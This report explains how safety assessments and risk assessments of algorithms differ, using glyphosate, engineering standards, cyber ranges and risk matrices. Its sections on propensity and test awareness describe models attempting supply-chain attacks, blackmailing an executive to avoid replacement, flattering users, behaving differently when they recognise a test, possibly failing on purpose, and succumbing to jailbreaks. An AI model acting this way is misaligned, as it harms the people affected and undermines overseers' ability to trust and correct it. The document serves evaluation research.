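# Safety assessment and risk assessment of algorithms: what each tests and how regulators combine them

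## What do safety assessment and risk assessment mean for an algorithm?

A safety assessment tests an algorithm's own properties: what it can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat them. Testers run the algorithm under conditions they set and usually compare the result with a pass mark. A risk assessment estimates how likely harm is once people use the algorithm, how many people the harm would reach, and how bad it would be. Toxicologists and engineers used both ideas long before AI companies and their regulators did, and most of the vocabulary comes from those earlier fields.

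An algorithm with the same safety result can pose very different risks depending on how it is used. Suppose testers ask a chatbot 10,000 questions about medicine doses and it gets ten wrong. The safety result is an error rate of one in a thousand. Now suppose a hospital uses the chatbot for 200 dosage questions a month, and a pharmacist checks every answer. If the real questions resemble the test questions, which is far from certain, the chatbot will give about one wrong answer every five months, and the pharmacist will probably catch it. At the same error rate, the risk is far greater in a public app that answers a million dosage questions a month, because about a thousand wrong answers go straight to patients.

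"Algorithmic risk assessment" also commonly means using an algorithm to assess people, which is a separate subject. Some courts use software that scores how likely defendants are to miss a hearing or commit a new offence, and judges consult the score when they decide on bail. Such a tool could itself be assessed. A tester could measure how often its scores are wrong, and an analyst could estimate how many people would be jailed because of those errors.

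### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

The standard reference for the basic terms is *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and usually cited as Guide 51. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This is too narrow for algorithms because it excludes, for example, the harm done by a program that wrongly rejects loan applications. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, doesn't define "harm", but its definition of a "serious incident", in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, covers breaches of fundamental-rights law and serious disruption of critical infrastructure as well as deaths and damaged property. A workable definition of harm for algorithms is therefore injury or damage to people, property, rights or society.

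A hazard is a property or condition that could cause harm, whether or not it ever does. The chatbot's tendency to get doses wrong is a hazard even before any patient asks a question. Exposure is how often the hazard could cause harm, and to how many people. Severity is how bad the harm is, which for a wrong dose ranges from a headache to death.

Likelihood is the probability that harm occurs. According to ISO/IEC, it depends on exposure, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the chatbot to cause harm, a patient has to ask about a dose, get a wrong answer, and take the pills before anyone notices the error.

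Guide 51 has no separate entry for reach, which is the number and kind of people or systems that a harm could affect. Article 3 of the EU AI Act includes reach in its definition of "systemic risk" from the most capable AI models. Reach probably deserves more attention with software than with physical products such as lawnmowers, because one faulty version of a model can expose millions of people to the same fault in a single afternoon.

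Under Article 3(2) of the AI Act, risk combines how probable harm is with how severe it would be, and ISO/IEC use nearly the same definition. Neither text specifies how to combine the two. The oldest method is to multiply them. According to *Definitions and Terminology*, a reference chapter on engineering terms, De Moivre first defined risk in a Royal Society paper of 1711, as the expected value of harm. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and severities s₁, s₂ and so on, the risk is p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … . To get this single number, someone must first measure injuries, lost money and violated rights on one scale.

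ISO/IEC define safety through risk, as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives a similar definition and adds that the line between tolerable and intolerable risk should be drawn case by case. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after designers have done what they can. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. They advise standards writers to avoid using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where possible, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

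Under this definition, "the model is safe" is a very strong claim to base on a test. A test measures a property of the model, but whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on who will use the model, what they will use it for, and how much harm the people affected are willing to accept, which no benchmark score can determine.

### From a hazard in the model to a risk in use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf criticized writers on AI for often using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Khlaaf returned to the engineering definitions, in which a hazard is a condition that can lead a system to produce harm, and a risk is the probability and severity of that hazard becoming reality.

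In the paper's worked example, the hazard is a language model (a program that generates text) producing output biased in ways that harm or benefit some groups more than others. To state the risk, Khlaaf adds a severity of "critical", a category that includes discriminatory harm leading to injuries to several people, and a likelihood of "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. These figures are illustrative, and Khlaaf regards determining such probabilities for AI systems as an open problem. An assessor could not narrow this hundredfold range from the description of the hazard alone, and would also need to know where the model will run and who will read its output.

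So it matters whether someone has assessed a model, a system or a deployment. The model is the trained algorithm. The system is the model together with its interface, tools, filters and any human checks. A deployment is a system in use in a particular place, for a particular purpose, among particular people. Article 3 of the AI Act makes a similar division, with separate definitions of a general-purpose AI model, an AI system and a "deployer", the person or body that uses a system under its own authority.

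A model can perform well in tests without making the system that uses it safe. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, give the example of a model that recognises objects well during parking. This does not make a driverless car safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. They argue that most evaluation stops at the model and so misses how tools and guardrails affect the wider system. A filter may remove a hazard present in the model alone, while access to a bank account may create a new one.

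Khlaaf argues that an assessment should also consider the conditions in which a system is used. A driverless car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in bad weather, so the car industry writes an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which the vehicle should work properly. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf found that most assessments of algorithms examine general properties without any such description, and proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

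Assessing an algorithm in the setting where it is used is plainly right for a hospital tool. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, because the developer may never hear about most of its uses. This is probably one reason developers put so much effort into testing the model itself.

### Glyphosate: a hazard verdict and a risk verdict

Chemical regulators have argued publicly over the same distinction for more than a decade. In March 2015 a working group at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic threat to humans, which looked like a contradiction to newspaper readers.

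Part of the gap comes from answering different questions. IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as "an agent that is capable of causing cancer" and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer at some level of exposure. The agency's reviews assess the hazard even where the risk seems low, partly because exposure is unknown for many populations. The word "probably" in the verdict describes the strength of the evidence, not a farmer's chance of falling ill. IARC (2015) judged that evidence "limited" in humans and "sufficient" in laboratory animals. The farmer's chance of falling ill depends on the type and extent of exposure and on how strong the effect is.

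Unlike a hazard classification, the European result includes exposure limits. EFSA (2015) set an acceptable daily intake for consumers of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 30 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. It set a lower limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram for people who work with the product. Specialists quoted in Reuters' *Mixed message on weed-killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty* (2015) thought both agencies were likely to be right, each in its own context.

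In the EU, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) judges glyphosate's hazard without considering exposure, and EFSA then assesses the risk, according to EFSA's overview, *Glyphosate*. ECHA's committee decided in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that the committee held to that view on 8 September 2026, after reviewing a rat study that reported tumours at or below the doses the EU accepts.

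So the Europeans and IARC disagree about the hazard too. They start from different evidence. IARC uses only publicly available studies, and it says many regulators rely mainly on unpublished industry data. They also apply different classification systems, as BfR, the German risk institute, notes in *Frequently asked questions regarding the different assessments of the carcinogenic effect*. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health reopened the argument in November 2026 with three analyses. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, welcomed them in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), while Health Nerd objected in the blog post *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) that they contained no new data.

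EFSA's later work also shows how much a risk finding can vary for one substance. In 2023, EFSA's *Glyphosate* announcement reported no "critical" concern, a label EFSA reserves for problems affecting every proposed use. But the review also found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses, and the assessors could not finish the part on consumers' diets because of gaps in the data.

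Both sorts of disagreement occur with algorithms. Two bodies may differ over a model because one tested what it can do and the other estimated what its users will do with it, or because they ran the same kind of test and got different results. It helps to find out which before taking sides. Algorithms differ from chemicals in one respect. A developer can change an AI system's hazards overnight by adding a tool or removing a filter, while glyphosate is the same molecule in every field.

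### The names are not fixed

Even toxicologists use the words "risk" and "hazard" inconsistently. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment rules on hazards. The title of IARC's series referred to the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" until 2019, when IARC changed the word to "hazards" to match what the series had been evaluating.

If safety means freedom from intolerable risk, a complete safety assessment has to include a risk assessment. A risk assessment in ISO/IEC's sense is also nearly a safety assessment, because it ends with a judgement on whether the risk exceeds the tolerable level. Usage in AI is looser still. Xia and Zhu, who set out to reconcile the vocabularies of AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists, classify risk assessment as one kind of "evaluation", alongside testing and benchmarking. AI researchers often call a test for dangerous capabilities a risk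 assessment, even when it doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to use those capabilities or how many people would be harmed.

Many AI researchers use "safety" in a further sense, to mean alignment, or making a system pursue the goals people want. Khlaaf objects that a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt somebody. To do its job, a driverless car must move into the correct lane for its turn. It must also avoid forcing other drivers to brake or swerve sharply, but this is a separate requirement, which an engineer only thinks to write after asking what the manoeuvre could do to others.

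Khlaaf distinguishes safety work, which protects the world from the system, from security work, which protects the system from hostile people and conditions around it. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan*, so Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning open. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required *anquan* evaluations, which Sheehan found were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights. English usage is changing as well. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) treated the change as a possible narrowing of focus.

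An assessment's title is poor evidence of what it contains, so it is better to look at what the assessors had to measure. Assessors carry out a safety assessment when they measure properties of a model or system under set conditions, and a risk assessment when they estimate the likelihood, reach and severity of harm in a given use. Many documents contain some of each.

The two assessments also require different people. Anyone with enough access to the model can test it, but estimating harm in use requires knowledge that the deployer or the people affected often have. Xia and Zhu note that developers' internal evaluations tend to leave these groups out.

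| | Safety assessment | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model or system | A model or system in a given use, with the people it affects |
| Question | What can it do, how does it tend to behave, and do its safeguards hold? | How likely is harm, whom would it reach, and how bad would it be? |
| Evidence | Test results under set conditions | Test results plus data or judgement about users, exposure, existing protections and past incidents |
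| Form of the result | A score, or a pass or fail against a threshold | An estimate or rating of risk, with its uncertainty, to compare with what is tolerable |
| Who can carry it out | Developers, outside laboratories or government testers with enough access | Developers, deployers or regulators who know the use, with help from affected people and subject experts |

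## What does a safety assessment test, and what does a pass prove?

A safety assessment can include three kinds of test. A capability test measures how well the model performs when testers try to get its best performance. A propensity test shows what the model does when testers don't push it in this way. A safeguard test measures how well the model's refusals, filters and monitoring hold up when testers attack them.

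*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates capability from propensity, which it calls "alignment". It covers models that might contribute to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It treats resistance to malicious users as part of an alignment test. Developers now often test this resistance separately, which makes sense because much of the protection comes from filters and account checks outside the model.

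A model passes a test for dangerous capabilities if it fails to complete the tasks. The testers then have to work out whether the model couldn't do them or whether they prompted it badly.

### Capability tests

Testers start with a way someone could cause harm, such as breaking into a company's network, and pick tasks the attacker would have to complete. Some tasks cover a single step and others the whole attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on an OpenAI model by the testing company Irregular, uses both kinds, along with a set called FrontierCyber that tests the model on real software and hardware.

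Shevlane and colleagues recommend tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that testers can see a model approaching a danger level before it reaches one. On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both did better on Hard than on Medium, so either the labels don't match what is difficult for a model or the differences are partly noise.

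The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They switch off refusals, since a refusal would look like inability, and give the model tools, good instructions and plenty of computing time. Poor elicitation can hide an ability for months. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Long after its release, researchers found that it performed much better on some problems when they prompted it to reason step by step.

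The result of a test also depends on the harness, the program that feeds a model its instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. The consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Someone who read only the original ranking would have concluded that the other 17 models posed much less of a threat.

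Computing time has a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. It tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks built by experts. On one range, The Last Ones, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and scores were still rising at that limit.

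Grading is easiest when the task has a definite end, such as recovering a particular password. Testers can also give partial credit. The attack in The Last Ones has 32 steps, and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of them on average. It finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. Which of these numbers to report depends on the attacker testers have in mind. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Irregular reports an average success rate for one of its test sets (59% for GPT-6 Astra) and the number of tasks solved at least once for another (20 of 22), so readers can't compare the two.

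Finally, someone compares the result with a threshold. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are mostly written in words. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". No benchmark score corresponds to "many" or "hardened", so people have to judge whether a model meets the threshold. GPT-6 Astra did well enough in OpenAI's early tests that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it strengthened its safeguards before it had a final answer.

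Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model did turn out to be OpenAI's first at that level. It also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. A perfect score is less informative than it looks because a much stronger model would get the same score.

A developer can't skip these tests just because it never trained a model to hack. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI concluded that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

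### Propensity tests

In a propensity test, testers give the model an ordinary task and a chance to misbehave without being asked to, such as a password it doesn't need or a shortcut that breaks a rule. They must not hint at the bad behaviour, or they will measure obedience instead of propensity. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they repeat the scenario hundreds of times. A person or another model then reads the records and counts how often the model misbehaved.

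Gooding describes such a test, which AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra. In 60 of 499 samples (12%), the model attempted supply-chain attacks against the maintainers of open-source projects. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. When the testers prohibited internet access, the count fell to 2 of 500.

GPT-6 Astra's rate is therefore 12% without an explicit prohibition and 0.4% with one, so neither figure is the model's overall propensity. The prohibition helps a great deal, but it doesn't always work.

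Shevlane and colleagues expected this to be the hardest kind of test to make comprehensive, because a model has to behave well across a very wide range of settings. They especially warned against relying on narrow evidence. For example, if a model says it doesn't mind being shut down, testers learn little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown.

### Safeguard tests

In a safeguard test, testers list requests the system should refuse, then try to get it to answer them. Their main tool is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. A grader counts how often the system gives real help, since a confused or useless reply isn't much of a failure.

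OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each new jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight attempts.

The real odds could be better or worse than this. Attackers learn from each refusal and share what works. But OpenAI monitors accounts and refuses more requests from those it considers high-risk, so the eighth attempt may never reach the model.

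A different approach is to hire skilled attackers and time them. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that works across many forbidden requests. Hours of expert effort are probably a better guide to security than a percentage, because a percentage depends on how good the attacks in the test set were. But another team might take less time than AISI did.

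### The statistics of a pass

Suppose a regulator sets a pass mark of 95% on 500 questions. China uses fixed pass marks of this sort for chatbots. A model can give 25 bad answers and still pass. A model that fails 6% of the time in the long run doesn't meet the standard, but it will still pass by luck in about one test out of five. If its developer is allowed five independent attempts, it will pass at least once about two times in three.

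Even a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in 500 trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which is about 5% if p is 0.6%. So after 500 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit after n clean trials at roughly 3/n.

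For a public chatbot with a million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

| Result | Observed rate | Upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 500 | 0% | about 0.6% |
| 2 in 500 (GPT-6 Astra, internet access prohibited) | 0.4% | about 1.3% |
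| 25 in 500 (a bare pass at 95%) | 5% | about 7% |
| 60 in 499 (GPT-6 Astra, no such prohibition) | 12% | about 15% |

These limits assume that the trials are independent, which is often untrue. If a tester writes 50 questions and rewords each one ten times, the 500 results may contain little more information than 50 would, and the upper limit after a test with no failures rises to about 6%. One run can also affect another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used progress a different model had already made against the same target. If testers don't reset the network between runs, the attempts are not independent.

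The limits also apply only to questions like those in the test. Five hundred clean answers to medical questions in English give no upper limit for legal questions, or for medical questions in Welsh. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its tests, but none of the tests that decided the release had measured flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas.

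Attackers are a harder problem because they don't choose their questions at random. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition to make AI agents break their own rules. Just over 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3%, but for most of the forbidden behaviours, nearly all the agents gave way within 10 to 100 attempts. An average failure rate doesn't measure how hard it is for a determined person to find a failure, which is what protects a system from attack.

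### Why the worst behaviour found is only a lower bound

Let h(x) be the harm a model would do in situation x. Testers try some set of situations T, which is a tiny part of the set of all possible situations, A. The worst harm in T can't be greater than the worst harm in A:

max h(x) over T ≤ max h(x) over A

The worst result found in testing equals the worst possible result only if the testers happened to include the worst situation, and they can't know that they did. More testing can reveal a worse result or leave the worst one found unchanged. One successful attack therefore proves that an attack can succeed, a possibility that a thousand failed attempts can't rule out.

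The worst case also becomes more severe over time. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model might later use other models as tools, including some that didn't exist at the time of testing. The Booz Allen harness had much the same effect.

The argument holds only for the conditions of the test, but people sometimes apply it more broadly. If testers remove the safeguards, the result isn't a lower bound on what an ordinary user could get from the public version. If a mistake makes the task easier than intended, the result may overstate what the model could do without the mistake.

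### Models that recognise a test

A safety assessment assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed "situational awareness" as a dangerous capability, partly because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each, though this was mostly a prediction at the time.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognize tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to identify the tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

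A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently in it. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found a difference in Claude Opus 4. The researchers gave the model control of a fictional company's email, let it discover that an executive planned to replace it, and included material it could use for blackmail. In one version, they asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

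The gap is more than eight to one, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. The researchers didn't assign the beliefs, so something else in a run, such as how closely the model had read the emails, might have influenced both. Still, the result makes a low rate of misconduct less reassuring.

The problem has since affected actual assessments. In 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo couldn't treat the results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

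If a model behaves well only in tests, 500,000 clean trials are no better than 500. Developers might also train a model to pass an audit. Shevlane and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only in the laboratory. They suggest that auditors keep some tests private and that researchers examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, though models are getting better at spotting the remaining signs of a test.

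Faking is less of a problem in capability tests, because a model can't carry out a break-in that is beyond its ability. But it could fail on purpose, so a poor score is still open to doubt.

### Zero Energy: one test in full

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had completed the hardest one.

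*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. It has separate Windows account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the business. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks.

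The designers of a typical cyber range plant a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to find. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes Zero Energy as having no planted route, so nobody could be sure in advance that one existed.

Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no account on that network. AISI told it to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password, and gave it no further guidance. The successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

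According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. That uncertainty matters little to an attacker who can pay another $168 to try again. A more serious limit is that all 12 runs took place on the same network. They show that the model's success there wasn't a fluke, but they sample only one company network.

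Several conditions made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. No security team was watching, and no person or AI responded to alarms, so nobody knows whether defenders would have noticed the intruder during those 15 hours. RAND argues that such tests should include active defenders.

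A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services directly. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The test shows that both models could find their own way to the administrator's password from this better position, but not that either could have got in from outside. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is probably still valid, since the older model presumably had the same advantage and still made no progress.

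Other conditions made the attack harder or lowered the measured ability. Zero Energy had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old equipment that real companies accumulate. AISI noted that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The network also ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services for logins and security. It is hard to say whether this made the attack easier or harder.

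The finding about the models is strong. With safeguards off, they can do original security research and take over a carefully hardened network for a few hundred dollars, which the previous model couldn't do at all. To estimate the likelihood of a real attack, an analyst would also need information the range doesn't provide: how many people want to attack such networks, whether they can obtain one of these models without its safeguards, and how often defenders would stop them.

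The test still gives organisations a reason to revise their own estimates. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Evidence about actual attacks has to come from other sources, and so far it looks quite different from Zero Energy. A week before that warning, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

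## How does a risk assessment estimate likelihood, reach and severity?

Testing a model produces a number, such as a failure rate. To estimate risk, an assessor has to combine that number with information about how many people will use the system, who might catch its mistakes, and what happens when nobody catches them.

Most methods follow roughly the same order. The assessor defines the use, then writes scenarios, which are short accounts of how harm could happen. Each scenario becomes a risk model, a chain of steps from the hazard to the harm with an estimate for every step. The assessor then works out how uncertain the result is and compares the result with a risk threshold, the most expected harm people will accept. In practice, assessors often go back and revise a scenario because trying to estimate a step shows that the scenario was too vague.

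### From a failure rate to a number of injuries

For a system that gives advice, the chain can be a simple product:

expected harm = relevant uses × failure rate × share not caught × share acted on × chance of serious harm

The figures in this example are invented. Testers ask a chatbot 2,000 questions about medication and it gives 10 unsafe answers, a failure rate of 0.5%. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.24% to 0.92%. A company puts the chatbot in a public app, where nobody checks the answers. A hospital gives the same chatbot to its staff, and a pharmacist catches 90% of the unsafe answers.

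| | Public app | Hospital tool |
|---|---|---|
| Medication questions a month | 40,000 | 400 |
| Unsafe answers, at 0.5% | 200 | 2 |
| Share not caught | 100% | 10% |
| Share of the rest that people act on | 5% | 50% |
| Unsafe answers that people act on | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance that acting causes serious injury | 10% | 10% |
| Serious injuries a month | 1 | 0.01 |

The app injures about one person a month and the hospital tool about one every eight years, so their risks differ about a hundredfold even though their test results were the same.

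All of that difference comes from the number of questions. The risk per question is one in 40,000 in both places, because hospital staff are ten times as likely as app users to act on an unsafe answer that reaches them, which cancels out the pharmacist's work. An assessor needs to report both the risk per question and the monthly total to show that the app hurts a hundred times as many people even though each question carries the same risk.

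The table covers only one level of severity. A fuller assessment would repeat the last step for deaths and for minor harm. It would also look at who asks the questions, since an overdose that makes a healthy adult sick might kill a small child.

An average can also hide how injuries cluster. If the chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names, everyone who asks about either of them may get the same bad answer. An average of one injury a month could then mean ten injuries in one month and none in the next nine.

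### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the estimates is sound only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. The 50% in the hospital column has to be the share of *uncaught* unsafe answers that staff act on. Suppose nine in ten unsafe answers are absurd, such as a tenfold overdose, and the pharmacist catches all of them but misses the remaining tenth, which look plausible. The pharmacist still catches 90%, but staff will probably act on nearly all of the plausible answers rather than half, which roughly doubles the risk.

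The calculation also assumes that the chatbot fails as often on real questions as it did on the test questions. If real users describe their symptoms badly or leave out the other drugs they take, the 0.5% may be much too low.

The estimates are also uncertain. The test interval alone would put the app's injuries at between 0.48 and 1.84 a month, but the shares that people act on, and the chance of injury when they do, are much harder to measure than the failure rate. Suppose the assessor thinks each of these could be three times too high or too low. Assessors usually combine such ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Here nine in ten results would fall between about 0.2 and 5 injuries a month.

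More testing would hardly narrow the range, which would still run from about 0.2 to 4.7 even if the testers knew the failure rate exactly. The assessor would do better to spend the money on studying what people do with the answers.

The range of 0.2 to 5 also assumes that the errors in the estimates are independent, so a guess that is too high often offsets one that is too low. If all the estimates were wrong in the same direction, the range would widen to roughly 0.06 to 15. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current AI risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. An AI system that is unexpectedly good at writing malware, for example, will probably also be good at avoiding detection. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because five estimates have ten pairs that might be related and ten estimates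 have 45.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating risk. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. One of the best-known comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. The current edition dates from May 2012 and was revised in September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. The standard has four classes of severity and six of likelihood, and the matrix rates each combination. The sixth likelihood class, "eliminated", is for hazards that designers have removed.

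| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Khlaaf recommends MIL-STD-882E as a starting point for AI. Many older engineering methods rely on the rate at which physical parts wear out or break at random. A fault in software's design, by contrast, will produce the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, and nobody can look up its average time to failure. MIL-STD-882E starts from the harm the whole system could do to people, so it can cover failures that no single component causes. Khlaaf's example of a biased language model has "critical" severity and "occasional" likelihood, which makes it a Serious risk in the standard's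 grid.

People can fill in a matrix quickly and without data, and doing so makes them write down what they mean by "critical". But the ratings lose a lot of information. Khlaaf's "occasional" class spans a hundredfold range, so two hazards in it can differ in likelihood by almost that much. The rating also depends on the unit. If an assessor rates the medication chatbot per question, the app and the hospital tool must go in the same cell, but if the assessor rates it per month, they may go in cells that are far apart.

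In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix of this kind can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The problem is worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the most severe events are also the rarest. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), ranking hazards at random can then work better than using the matrix, and such correlations are common in practice.

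A small grid shows how this can happen. It divides likelihood at 50% and severity at 50 points out of 100, and rates a hazard "low" if it is below both lines, "high" if it is above both, and "medium" otherwise. A hazard with a 40% likelihood and a severity of 35 gets a "low" rating, and its expected harm is 14 points. A hazard with a 70% likelihood and a severity of 5 gets "medium", though its expected harm is only 3.5. If the likelihood and severity of every hazard on the list add up to 75, as these do, every "low" hazard is worse than every "medium" one. Someone who followed the grid would fix the less harmful hazards first, and would do better choosing at random.

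AI hazards probably often follow this pattern, with trivial errors every minute and disasters that may never happen. But Cox's critique applies to the grid and does little to weaken Khlaaf's reasons for using the standard. An assessor can use the standard to find hazards and describe how bad they would be, then estimate the most important ones with numbers.

### A quantitative model of AI-assisted ransomware

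Quantitative AI risk modelling is most developed for cyber misuse, partly because insurers wanted estimates of cyber risk long before AI companies did. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how the insurance industry pushed security specialists to express this risk in monetary terms. Records of real attacks are also available, although they are incomplete.

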